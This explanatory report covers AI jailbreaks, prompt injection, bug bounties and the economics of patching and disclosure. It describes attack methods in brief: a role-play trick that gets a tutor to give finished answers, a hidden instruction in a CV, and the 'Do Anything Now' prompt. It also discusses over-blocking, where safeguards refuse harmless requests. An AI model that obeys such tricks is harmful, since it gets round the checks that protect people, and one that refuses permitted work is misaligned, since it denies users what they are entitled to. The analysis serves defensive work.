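# Publicly disclosed AI jailbreaks and bug bounties: the incentives and the evidence

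## What are jailbreaks, disclosure and bug bounties?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for help with weapons, computer break-ins and other dangerous work. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a jailbreak as surrounding such a request with extra text so that the model answers anyway.

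Someone who finds a jailbreak can tell the developer, publish it, sell it, use it or do nothing. Public disclosure means publishing a flaw, with or without warning the developer. Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. A bug bounty is a developer's standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. These practices come from software security, and AI companies adopted them late and only in part.

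Suppose a school runs a homework tutor on a language model and wants it to give hints but never finished answers. A pupil who asks for the answer to question 4 gets a hint. The pupil then jailbreaks the tutor by asking for a short play in which a teacher reads the answer aloud, and the tutor writes the play, answer included. If the same trick works for history, chemistry and French, it is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many different forbidden requests. The school might now add a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that watches inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous ones (here, anything that looks like a finished answer). If the trick still gets through, the school can retrain the classifier on examples of it. This is a patch, which is any change that stops a known flaw from being exploited. The tutor may then also refuse to help pupils with a real play for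 drama class. Refusal of harmless requests by cautious safeguards is called over-blocking.

Prompt injection is a related attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, to make the agent act against its user's interests. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview. Unlike a jailbreaker, who wants the forbidden output, the recruiter doesn't know that anything is wrong. The distinction affects who gets paid, because OpenAI's general safety bounty covers harmful actions by its agents but not jailbreaks.

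There is no fixed measure of whether a jailbreak is "universal". CNAS applies the word to any added text that works across many requests, possibly in unrelated fields. The rules of the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, require a method that draws out detailed answers to a set of biological questions, so a method could win the bounty and still fail on cyberattacks. Two firms' counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore hard to compare unless both publish their questions. Narrow jailbreaks, which rank below universal ones, unlock one specific behaviour. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the safeguards on one of its models, adds a "minor" category for jailbreaks that are very unlikely to do harm and reach only requests the classifier blocks out of caution.

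### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

A software vulnerability is usually a mistake in code. A programmer rewrites the faulty lines, which removes the mistake from every machine that installs the update. David C uses SQL injection as a contrasting example. In this attack, known for nearly 30 years, someone types commands into a data field on a website and the database runs them. Programmers can fix the underlying flaw with parameterised queries, a way of writing the code so that the database never treats what a visitor types as a command.

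A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data, because it predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text so far. David C concludes that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. CNAS reaches a similar conclusion about jailbreaks because a model learns from examples when to refuse, and better examples make the learned approximation more accurate but not perfect.

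A patch for a jailbreak therefore blocks a pattern and leaves the underlying weakness in place. Lists of banned phrases work poorly because attackers can reword a prompt in endless ways. Retraining a classifier works better but can produce more false positives. After outside researchers got past the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier that by its own account blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and also flags more harmless coding requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, are more hopeful about patches. Both have found and reported jailbreaks, and they point out that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Such methods make a report more valuable to the developer, but they don't protect against classes of attack that nobody has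 reported.

Jailbreaks are also less predictable than most bugs in code, which do the same thing each time under the same conditions. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a jailbreak may succeed on the third attempt and fail on the next five. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test from an industry consortium, lists in its references a paper on this "stochasticity problem" and another recommending that evaluators report a distribution of success rates instead of a single figure. Bounty organisers have to decide how often a method must work before they pay for it. Randomness also slows triage, in which staff check incoming reports to decide which are real, new and serious. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that in September 2025 the NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government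 body that tests AI models, warned that triage could carry significant overheads and advised developers to make reports easy to track and reproduce.

Severity is even harder to pin down, because it depends on what other tools can do as well as what the model can do. Anthropic illustrated this in July 2026 with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have given an attacker something new and dangerous. The same behavior from a present-day model would give the attacker nothing new, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

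Anthropic's draft severity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, builds this in. It adds up scores on four axes:

- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth: how many distinct offensive tasks the same technique works on
- ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique

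A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is classed as informational and isn't scored further. As a result, the same technique can be rated minor against this year's model and serious against next year's. Anthropic is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, several of which sell AI models and so have a stake in the scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the effort but argue that developers have a reputational reason to understate severity.

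One jailbreak method may also work on several firms' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models, using combinations of simple, public techniques. Software products also share flaws, but since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has taken in reports, brokered fixes among the affected vendors and published advisories once fixes are out. AI has only the beginnings of such a system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, so a finder who wants every affected firm to know must write to each one. The researchers built a tool that sends a single report to several developers and coordinators at once, but it depends on the recipients choosing to act.

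### How a flaw reaches the developer

Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" to mean any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a policy on safety or security, whether or not anyone has come to harm. A developer can learn of a flaw in several ways. The table shows how each usually works, though individual programmes differ.

| Route | Who pays | Who learns of the flaw | When |
|---|---|---|---|
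| Developer's own staff | Developer, in salaries | Developer | Before release and after |
| Hired testers | Developer, for time or services | Developer and testers | Mostly before release |
| Bug bounty | Developer, per valid flaw | Developer and finder | Before release or after, depending on the programme |
| Unpaid report | Nobody; the finder gives the time | Developer, and others if the finder later publishes | After release |
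| Public post | Nobody; the finder may gain attention | Everyone at once, attackers included | After release, often before a fix |
| Government testers | Taxpayers | Developer and agency; the public may get a summary | Before release and after |
| Observed misuse | Developer, for monitoring; victims, if harm is done | Attacker first, then developer | During or after an attack |

Hired testers work under a red-team contract, which pays them for their time or services regardless of what they find. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, tests models before release for many of the leading developers. He and Barton-Cooper write that even FAR.AI's experience is uneven, since companies listen but dispute how severe the flaws are and set their own timetable for fixes.

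Government testers can get deeper access to AI systems than the public does. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes its ongoing voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI used such access to find more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the safeguards around GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two more in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Jailbreaks may not usually be fixed that quickly, since CAISI's attack chained traditional software flaws with hijacking the agent.

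*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws, even unpaid, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Where a contact address exists, researchers may still get no substantive response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Researchers also take a legal risk, since probing a model for harmful output breaks most developers' usage policies. Developers can offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to ban or sue researchers who test in good faith, but at many firms it is unclear whether this covers jailbreaks.

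Bounties for jailbreaks usually come with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids testers from revealing their findings without consent. Anthropic's NDA covers even flaws the company has already fixed. People who refuse to sign or are not accepted into the programme often post their jailbreaks on X instead, so the developer learns of them at the same time as people who might misuse them.

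A developer can also discover a weakness by watching for abuse. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That figure is weak evidence of how many flaws developers find this way, because it counts accounts rather than jailbreaks and includes only cases with enough detail to study.

### From public prompts to paid reports

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when language models were still trivial to jailbreak. The best-known early jailbreak was "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a block of text that anyone could copy and paste into almost any request. CNAS describes it as fully universal, working on questions about cyberattacks, weapons and sexual content.

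On 11 April 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced a bug bounty with rewards from $200 to $20,000. It covered security flaws such as exposed keys but excluded jailbreaks. The rules, as quoted at the time in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, described model safety issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI asked people to report these issues through a separate form, without payment. It also barred participants in the bounty from publishing what they submitted. Katie Moussouris, who had built Microsoft's first bounty, called that condition shortsighted.

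OpenAI had described the technical difference correctly, but reports of jailbreaks can still be worth buying, because a developer can train a classifier on a pattern even when it cannot remove the cause. In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered invited participants up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak against an unreleased safeguard system. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. That was slightly too strong, since Anthropic's announcement mentions an earlier invitation-only programme that had rewarded reports of safety issues in its public models, though without a price for universal jailbreaks in particular.

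Anthropic offered a bounty for "universal" jailbreaks. It gave participants ten forbidden queries and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find one. By August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI ran bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and similar weapons, and Anthropic's top reward had reached $35,000. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

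The safeguards themselves have improved over these years, but not to the point where outside reports are unnecessary. AISI found some way past the protections of every system it tested, as UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) relates, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists all jailbreaks. Research on ordinary software vulnerabilities has a much longer record than research on AI flaws, though the differences between the two limit how far its results carry over. Between them, the two bodies of evidence have three questions to answer:

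- Why do developers rely so much on reactive patching, the fixing of flaws after release once somebody has shown them, when they expect outsiders to break their safeguards?
- Does a company gain or lose when an outsider publishes a jailbreak that its customers, its attackers and its government can all read?
- Do bounties and red-team contracts bring in serious flaws that the developer would otherwise have missed, or do they mostly pay for reports that would have arrived anyway?

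## Why do developers fix jailbreaks after release?

Developers release models that they expect outsiders to jailbreak, mainly because further testing eventually costs them more than it saves. Testers can't find every jailbreak, a late launch loses sales, and users will look for flaws for free once the model is out. Much of the harm from the remaining jailbreaks also falls on people who aren't the developer's customers. Research on ordinary software explains much of this, but it applies poorly in fields where a single jailbreak could contribute to a disaster. In those fields, developers do more of the work before release.

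### Why testing misses jailbreaks

A tester can't try every prompt. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^100 possible 20-token prompts, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so testers concentrate on kinds of attack that have worked before. Finding no jailbreaks shows only that those kinds of attack failed. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rapid Response* that outsiders had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of their release.

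Each hour of testing also tends to find less than the hour before. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, use a standard assumption from research on software reliability, that new bugs turn up at a rate proportional to the number nobody has found yet:

dD/dt = λ(t) × (B − D)

Here B is the number of bugs at the start, D is the number found by time t, and λ is the detection rate per remaining bug. If λ stays constant, the number of bugs left falls by the same fraction every month. Testers who find 20 of 40 bugs in the first month will find 10 in the second and 5 in the third, while their wages stay the same.

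August and Niculescu assume that the firm does all the testing before release and users do all of it afterwards, so after release λ grows with the number of users who send in reports. A popular product soon has far more people looking for flaws than its maker could hire. They cite a 2002 memo in which Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, said automatic error reports had helped the company address, in one update, 29% of the errors involving Windows XP and the applications running on it.

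This account only partly fits jailbreaks. A crash annoys the user, and the computer can report it automatically. A successful jailbreak gives the user what they asked for, so nothing prompts them to report it, and they have a reason not to if they want it to keep working. After release, many people search for jailbreaks without pay, but developers learn of a smaller share of what they find than of ordinary bugs. Even for ordinary software, August and Niculescu show that a firm may sometimes do better to delay its launch when users report more errors. An early launch exposes customers to more bugs, which slows sales and reduces the firm's goodwill.

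### The "sell first, fix later" model

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a firm that chooses when to release a buggy product and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. In the model, a patch is a fixed cost. A software firm pays to write the patch once and distributes copies for almost nothing, whereas a car maker with a faulty brake has to repair every car it has sold. The patch's cost per customer falls as the market grows, which gives the software firm a reason to release early, with more bugs, and fix them once it has more customers. Spending on patches and early release also reinforce each other, because a firm that can patch well can launch sooner.

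Competition adds to the pressure. When Arora and his colleagues put two firms in the model, the one whose product offers customers more value always launches earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers get it sooner and the firm invests more in fixing it. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) also found evidence that competition affects how long vendors take to patch a flaw they share.

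The 2006 journal version of *Sell First, Fix Later* concludes that a monopolist releases software later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, contrary to the usual complaint that software is rushed. A launch with known flaws doesn't by itself show that the firm launched too early.

Most people use chatbots that run on the developer's own computers, so the developer bears more of the cost when something goes wrong. *Patching the Cloud* finds in its model that, despite this cost, a vendor that hosts its own software does best to release it earlier and with more defects than a vendor whose customers run the software themselves, and to patch a smaller share of those defects.

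All of this is theory about ordinary software, and several of its assumptions fail for AI models:

- **A patch costs the same however many customers there are.** A jailbreak patch often makes a classifier block more harmless requests, and that cost grows with the number of customers.
- **A patch removes the bug.** *Incentivizing Deep Fixes*, a paper on software bugs, distinguishes a deep fix, which corrects the root cause, from a shallow fix, which suppresses the symptoms and may leave related bugs to appear soon after. Retraining a classifier is usually a shallow fix.
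- **The firm can still patch after release.** This holds for hosted models, where a new classifier protects every customer at once. It fails when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can then run a copy that the developer can't change. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that users of such models can cheaply remove trained refusals and switch off any classifiers.
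- **Flaws hurt the people who buy the product.** August and Niculescu describe the 2006 model as one in which sales depend on the release date and the level of patching. A firm that neglects its customers loses sales. With a jailbreak, the customer may be the attacker.

### Harm to people who aren't customers

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. The victims of such attacks are not the developer's customers, so they can't put pressure on it by cancelling a subscription. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and firms tend to spend too little on preventing such costs. *AI Safety is a Market Failure*, from the Indian policy think tank the Takshashila Institution,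 applies this to AI, arguing that safety research benefits people other than the firm that pays for it, so firms lack a direct incentive to do enough.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. A developer has finished a model that contains 40 serious jailbreaks nobody has found. Each extra month of testing finds half of those that remain and costs the developer $11 million ($10 million in lost profit and $1 million for testers). Each jailbreak left at release costs the developer $0.3 million in staff time, refunds and lost goodwill, and does $1 million of harm to other people before the developer patches it.

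| Extra testing | Jailbreaks left | Delay and testing | Developer's cost from jailbreaks | Developer's total | Harm to others | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | $0 | $12m | **$12m** | $40m | $52m |
| 1 month | 20 | $11m | $6m | $17m | $20m | $37m |
| 2 months | 10 | $22m | $3m | $25m | $10m | **$35m** |
| 3 months | 5 | $33m | $1.5m | $34.5m | $5m | $39.5m |

If the developer counts only its own costs, it should release immediately, because the first month of testing would cost it $11 million and save it $6 million. If it also counts harm to others, the first month saves $26 million and the second saves $13 million, so both are worthwhile. The third month is not, because it saves only $6.5 million.

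Even with everyone's costs included, immediate release is best when the harm per jailbreak is below $250,000. A month of testing is best from $250,000, two months from $800,000, and three from $1.9 million. The table leaves out what customers lose while they wait for a useful product, and including that loss would raise these thresholds.

Fast patching can change which release time has the lowest combined total. Suppose that each jailbreak does $100,000 of harm a day and that the $1 million figure assumes a patch after ten days. If the developer could patch in two days, the harm from each would fall to $200,000, and immediate release would again have the lowest total ($20 million, against $21 million with a month of testing).

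But a patch doesn't help if the first use of a jailbreak does all the damage. If one jailbreak in a thousand led to a disaster costing $10 billion, the average harm per jailbreak would be $10 million, and the best choice would be to test for five months before release. The developer's own costs wouldn't change, so it would still prefer to release immediately unless somebody made it pay for the disaster.

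### The cost of over-blocking

A developer can also release a model early with safeguards that block anything remotely suspicious, and relax them later. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent almost all biology queries to a less capable model. Anthropic says that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In August 2026, after rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, the company reported diverting about 85% fewer biology queries in its own tests. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

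This is a company's account of its own choice, but it is unusually direct evidence that a developer weighs safeguards against the downsides of delay. It also shows that "fixing after release" can mean reducing false alarms as well as blocking jailbreaks.

Harmful requests are rare, so a stricter classifier can block many more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stops. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 900 of these and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless requests, or about 10,000. The developer then tightens the classifier so that it catches 990 harmful requests, but it now blocks 1% of the harmless ones, or about 100,000. That is roughly 1,000 more harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one stopped.

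The customers who sent those harmless requests can complain or move to a rival, but the people whom the other 90 requests might have hurt will never know about them. After Fable 5 launched with a wider safety margin than earlier models, users complained that it was too restrictive, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports. The day-to-day pressure on a developer is therefore mostly to block less.

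The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers can more easily defend against a type of misuse that few harmless requests resemble. For example, hardly any customers need instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, but programmers ask for help with security flaws every day.

### How developers patch a jailbreak, and how fast

Patching usually means training a classifier to recognise the new attack. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional routine at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that sells safeguards for language models. A security team discovers the attack, analysts triage it, annotators label fresh examples, and engineers retrain and deploy the classifier. Each threat took a few days to a couple of weeks, and the team could handle only three or four new ones a month.

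Much of the delay comes from collecting examples, and Peng and colleagues showed in 2024 that a developer may need very few. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote 1,000 variations on each example, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers used these variations and a set of harmless queries to retrain a classifier that checks inputs. Averaged over three target models, the success rate of the six strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. The success rate of altered versions that the classifier hadn't seen, such as Morse code where the examples had used other ciphers, fell by a factor of more than 15.

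Retraining made the classifier refuse only slightly more harmless queries. The increase may be larger in practice, because the harmless queries in the test came from the same collection as those in the training data. The experiment also assumed that the developer can spot a successful jailbreak after the model has answered, so the first attacks would still succeed. The altered attacks were variants of the six known strategies, so the figures don't show how well the classifier would handle an unrelated one.

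Later work has brought the idea into commercial use. Ming and colleagues, some of whom work at Sangfor, built a system in which AI agents write the training examples, check them and retrain the classifier. They report that it adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours with about 2 hours of human effort, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Over two months from April 2026, it handled 14 of 15 new threats without people taking over. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and the threats the researchers describe in detail include gambling and misinformation as well as jailbreaks, so the figures are weak evidence about safeguards against weapons.

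Speed also varies with the attack. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a similar defence, needed a median of 2 update rounds to reach its best performance, but up to 38 for some attacks.

Even with faster retraining, someone still has to find the jailbreak. Sangfor's security team still collects new techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums, because jailbreaks vary too much for reliable automatic detection. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for newly published jailbreak datasets on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, with no human involved, but it can only learn from what people have chosen to publish.

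Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Google, by contrast, has defended its decision not to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks by stating that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They dispute this, pointing to methods for fixing jailbreaks with only a few examples.

The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by a fix. Google is right if a fix means removing the underlying weakness, which nobody knows how to do. Anthropic also allows for hard cases. Under its draft severity scale, assessors can raise the rating of a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch. But most of the harm that a developer can prevent in the short term comes from attacks that already work, and a shallow fix is often enough to stop those.

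The June 2026 bypass of Fable 5 supports the faster estimate, since Anthropic took about two weeks to review it and train a classifier against it. The company has also promised to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak. But the US government was involved in the June case, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to hurry, and the company may take much longer to act on an email from a stranger.

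### What effort before release can achieve

Measurements by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that developers can make safeguards harder to break by working on them before launch. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. They broke the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The later system required a new attack and took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

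Davies (2025) gives the same figures in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, and calls time "a pretty rough metric". Two systems are too few to show a trend, and the testers get more skilled each year, which would make the later system look weaker than it is. A novice would need far longer than the institute's experts did. Still, a determined group could easily spare seven hours of an expert's time.

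The comparison also comes from one of the best-defended fields. Davies reports that jailbreaking a single model took about 5 hours for requests for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Models don't become much harder to jailbreak just by becoming more capable. Using data from a public contest, the institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attack. It found an R² of 0.097, so differences in capability account for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies describes a slight positive trend, far smaller than the 40-fold gain. He and the institute attribute most of the improvement to deliberate investment in measures such as separate classifiers and extra training. A correlation across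 models can't prove that investment was the cause, but the large gaps between fields within a single model are hard to explain otherwise.

Developers therefore have some choice about how much to fix before release, and they have made the effort mainly where a jailbreak could contribute to mass harm. Anthropic blocked most biology queries at launch, and in the month before Fable 5 came out it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cyber safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI also have government and hired testers attack their systems before release. This is roughly what the worked example would predict for a developer that expects to suffer some of the harm from a disaster, through regulation, lost trust or legal action.

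### Does the law reward developers for ignoring reports?

A developer would have more reason to test if it had to pay for harm to others. With the invented figure of $1 million per jailbreak, it would test for a month before release if it expected to pay more than a quarter of the harm. Tort law, which lets people sue those who harm them, could have this effect. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that tort law has an important but secondary role in governing advanced AI and could help fill the gap until governments regulate.

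The same law may also discourage a developer from reading reports. To prove negligence, a plaintiff generally has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. A dated report in the developer's files helps to show a lack of care because it proves the developer knew about the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a 2024 warning by legal scholars that "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence", and conclude that developers have a perverse incentive to leave reports unanswered.

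In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, though it later backed away from the bill. The testimony has been cited as evidence that liability worries developers. It shows that OpenAI cares about lawsuits, but not that any developer has ignored a jailbreak report for fear of one. Reports would also go unanswered if a safety team were understaffed.

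Ignoring reports carries legal risk too. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force because US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable as well as by what is common in an industry. On that reasoning, a developer that disregards a standard for handling reports gives plaintiffs evidence of carelessness. The finder also keeps a copy of the report, so Barton-Cooper can produce the email he sent to xAI whether or not anyone there read it.

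Publicity further weakens the case for silence. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects some courts to decide that a third party's misuse breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the harm, and others to decide that the developer should have foreseen the misuse, particularly if its safeguards were inadequate. When a jailbreak has spread widely on X, misuse is foreseeable even if the developer has no report of it on file. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains that under strict liability, plaintiffs wouldn't have to prove a lack of reasonable care. A record of what the developer knew would therefore matter much less.

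US courts haven't resolved these questions. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that they have not adopted a general duty of care for AI developers. Garcia v. Character Technologies settled before the court reached the merits, and in Raine v. OpenAI the court had yet to rule on duty or causation. Both cases concern harm to a chatbot's own users. Someone hurt by a jailbreaker would also have to show that the developer owed a duty to people other than its users.

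Another essay in Lawfare discusses whether AI companies should have such a duty once they know that a user is dangerous, as therapists do in 29 US states. If courts extended the duty in that form, developers would have a stronger reason to avoid learning about dangers, unless courts also penalised them for choosing not to look.

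## Does disclosure help or hurt software vendors?

Disclosure usually hurts a software vendor somewhat, while its effect on the vendor's customers depends on the timing. Once a flaw is public, the vendor's share price dips and it patches faster, but attackers also start sooner. Whether customers benefit depends largely on how likely an attacker was to find the flaw anyway, and the two best-known estimates of that chance differ by a factor of about three. Nearly all of this research concerns code that customers ran on their own computers, and most of it appeared between 2004 and 2017.

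### How a deadline moves the patch forward

Suppose someone finds a flaw and reports it to a coordinator such as CERT. The coordinator tells the vendor and promises to keep the flaw secret for a fixed time. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model what the vendor does next. In simplified notation, it picks the patch date that makes its own total cost as low as possible:

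V(τ) = C(τ) + λ × L(τ, T)

- τ is the number of days the vendor takes to release a patch.
- T is the number of days before the coordinator publishes the flaw.
- C(τ) is the cost of producing the patch, which is higher when the vendor hurries.
- L(τ, T) is the customers' total loss from attacks, which grows with every day they wait and grows faster once the flaw is public.
- λ (lambda) is the share of that loss that the vendor bears itself, for instance through lost sales. It lies between 0 and 1.

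The cost to society is C + L, without λ, so a vendor that bears only part of its customers' loss tends to patch too late. The coordinator can't change λ, but it can shorten T, which makes delay more expensive for the vendor.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. A patch costs the vendor $8.1 million divided by the number of days it takes to produce, so halving the time doubles the cost. While the flaw is secret, customers lose $4,000 a day to the few attackers who have found it themselves. Once it is public, they lose $36,000 a day. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses, and every customer installs the patch on the day it comes out.

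| Coordinator publishes | Vendor patches | Cost of patch | Customers' loss | Vendor's own cost | Patch plus customers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Day 90 | $90,000 | $360,000 | **$180,000** | $450,000 |
| Day 45 | Day 45 | $180,000 | $180,000 | $225,000 | **$360,000** |
| Day 30 | Day 30 | $270,000 | $120,000 | $300,000 | $390,000 |
| At once | Day 30 | $270,000 | $1,080,000 | $540,000 | $1,350,000 |

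With a 45-day deadline, the vendor patches on exactly day 45, because waiting one more day would save it about $4,000 in development but add $9,000 in losses, and patching a day earlier would cost about $4,000 to save $1,000. Arora and colleagues also find that the patch and the disclosure sometimes fall on the same day. The flaw is then never public without a patch, so customers benefit from the threat of publication without being harmed by publication itself. Immediate publication is far worse for customers because it exposes them to every attacker for 30 days.

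The deadline lowers the combined cost only if the vendor bears enough of the loss. Suppose it bears 1% instead of a quarter. Without a deadline, it would patch on day 450, at a combined cost of about $1.8 million. A 45-day deadline would bring the patch forward to day 150, but the flaw would be public for the last 105 of those days, and the combined cost would rise to about $4 million.

Vendors often object that deadlines lead to sloppy patches. Arora and colleagues extend the model to let the vendor choose the patch's quality, and find that more time doesn't always produce a better one. In their model, workarounds, such as switching off the faulty feature until a patch arrives, make earlier disclosure more attractive because some customers can protect themselves once they know about the flaw, but customers who can't use a workaround may end up worse off.

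### Patch speed and share prices

Vendors seem to respond to publication as the model predicts. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compared how quickly vendors patched before and after disclosure, using combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. Disclosure multiplied the chance of a patch arriving at any given moment by nearly 2.5. For example, raising a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch from 1% to 2.5% would cut the typical wait from about 69 days to about 27.

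Vendors patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. Vendors were slower when the disclosure came from someone other than CERT, so the publisher's standing may also matter. However, the study did not randomize whether flaws were disclosed early or late. A researcher might publish early because a flaw is important or easy to fix, and the vendor would patch such a flaw quickly anyway. The study adjusts for severity, but such adjustments can't completely remove this problem.

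Other firms can also disclose a vendor's flaw. In their study of competition and patching, Arora, Forman and colleagues found that vendors patched a flaw faster when more firms' products had it, even if those firms sold to different markets. One plausible reason is that the first firm to patch reveals the flaw in the other firms' products.

Telang and Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, studied 147 announcements of software flaws from newspapers and sources such as CERT. For each, they estimated how the vendor's shares would normally have moved with the market that day, and treated the difference between the actual and estimated movement as the effect of the news. Vendors' shares lost about 0.6% on average, and more when the vendor was small, its market was competitive, the flaw was severe or no patch was available.

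A 0.6% loss is small compared with the ordinary swings in a technology company's share price, but for a firm worth $100 billion it amounts to $600 million. The figure probably overstates the effect of a typical flaw, because newspapers report the serious ones. It also reflects what investors expected in the first day or so, which may differ from the sales the vendor eventually lost.

An earlier working paper from the project, *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, reports that a third party's announcement of a flaw reduced a vendor's market value no more than the vendor's own announcement did. A vendor that expected nobody else to find a flaw therefore had little financial reason to announce it. But vendors lost more when no patch was available, which gave them a reason to prefer coordinated disclosure to a surprise announcement.

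### How attackers respond

Publishing a flaw informs attackers as well as customers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on flaws released through full disclosure, which makes the details available to everyone, with attacks on flaws released through more limited channels. After full disclosure, attacks tended to start sooner, spread faster, and reach more of the potential targets. The difference was greater when many other flaws were being disclosed around the same time. The researchers suggest that attackers may deliberately strike when defenders are busy.

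The total volume of attacks didn't change, however. Full disclosure made attacks come earlier in a flaw's life and spread them over more targets. This is still bad for customers, because an earlier attack is more likely to reach them before they have installed a patch. But the result doesn't support the stronger claim that publishing causes attacks that would otherwise never happen.

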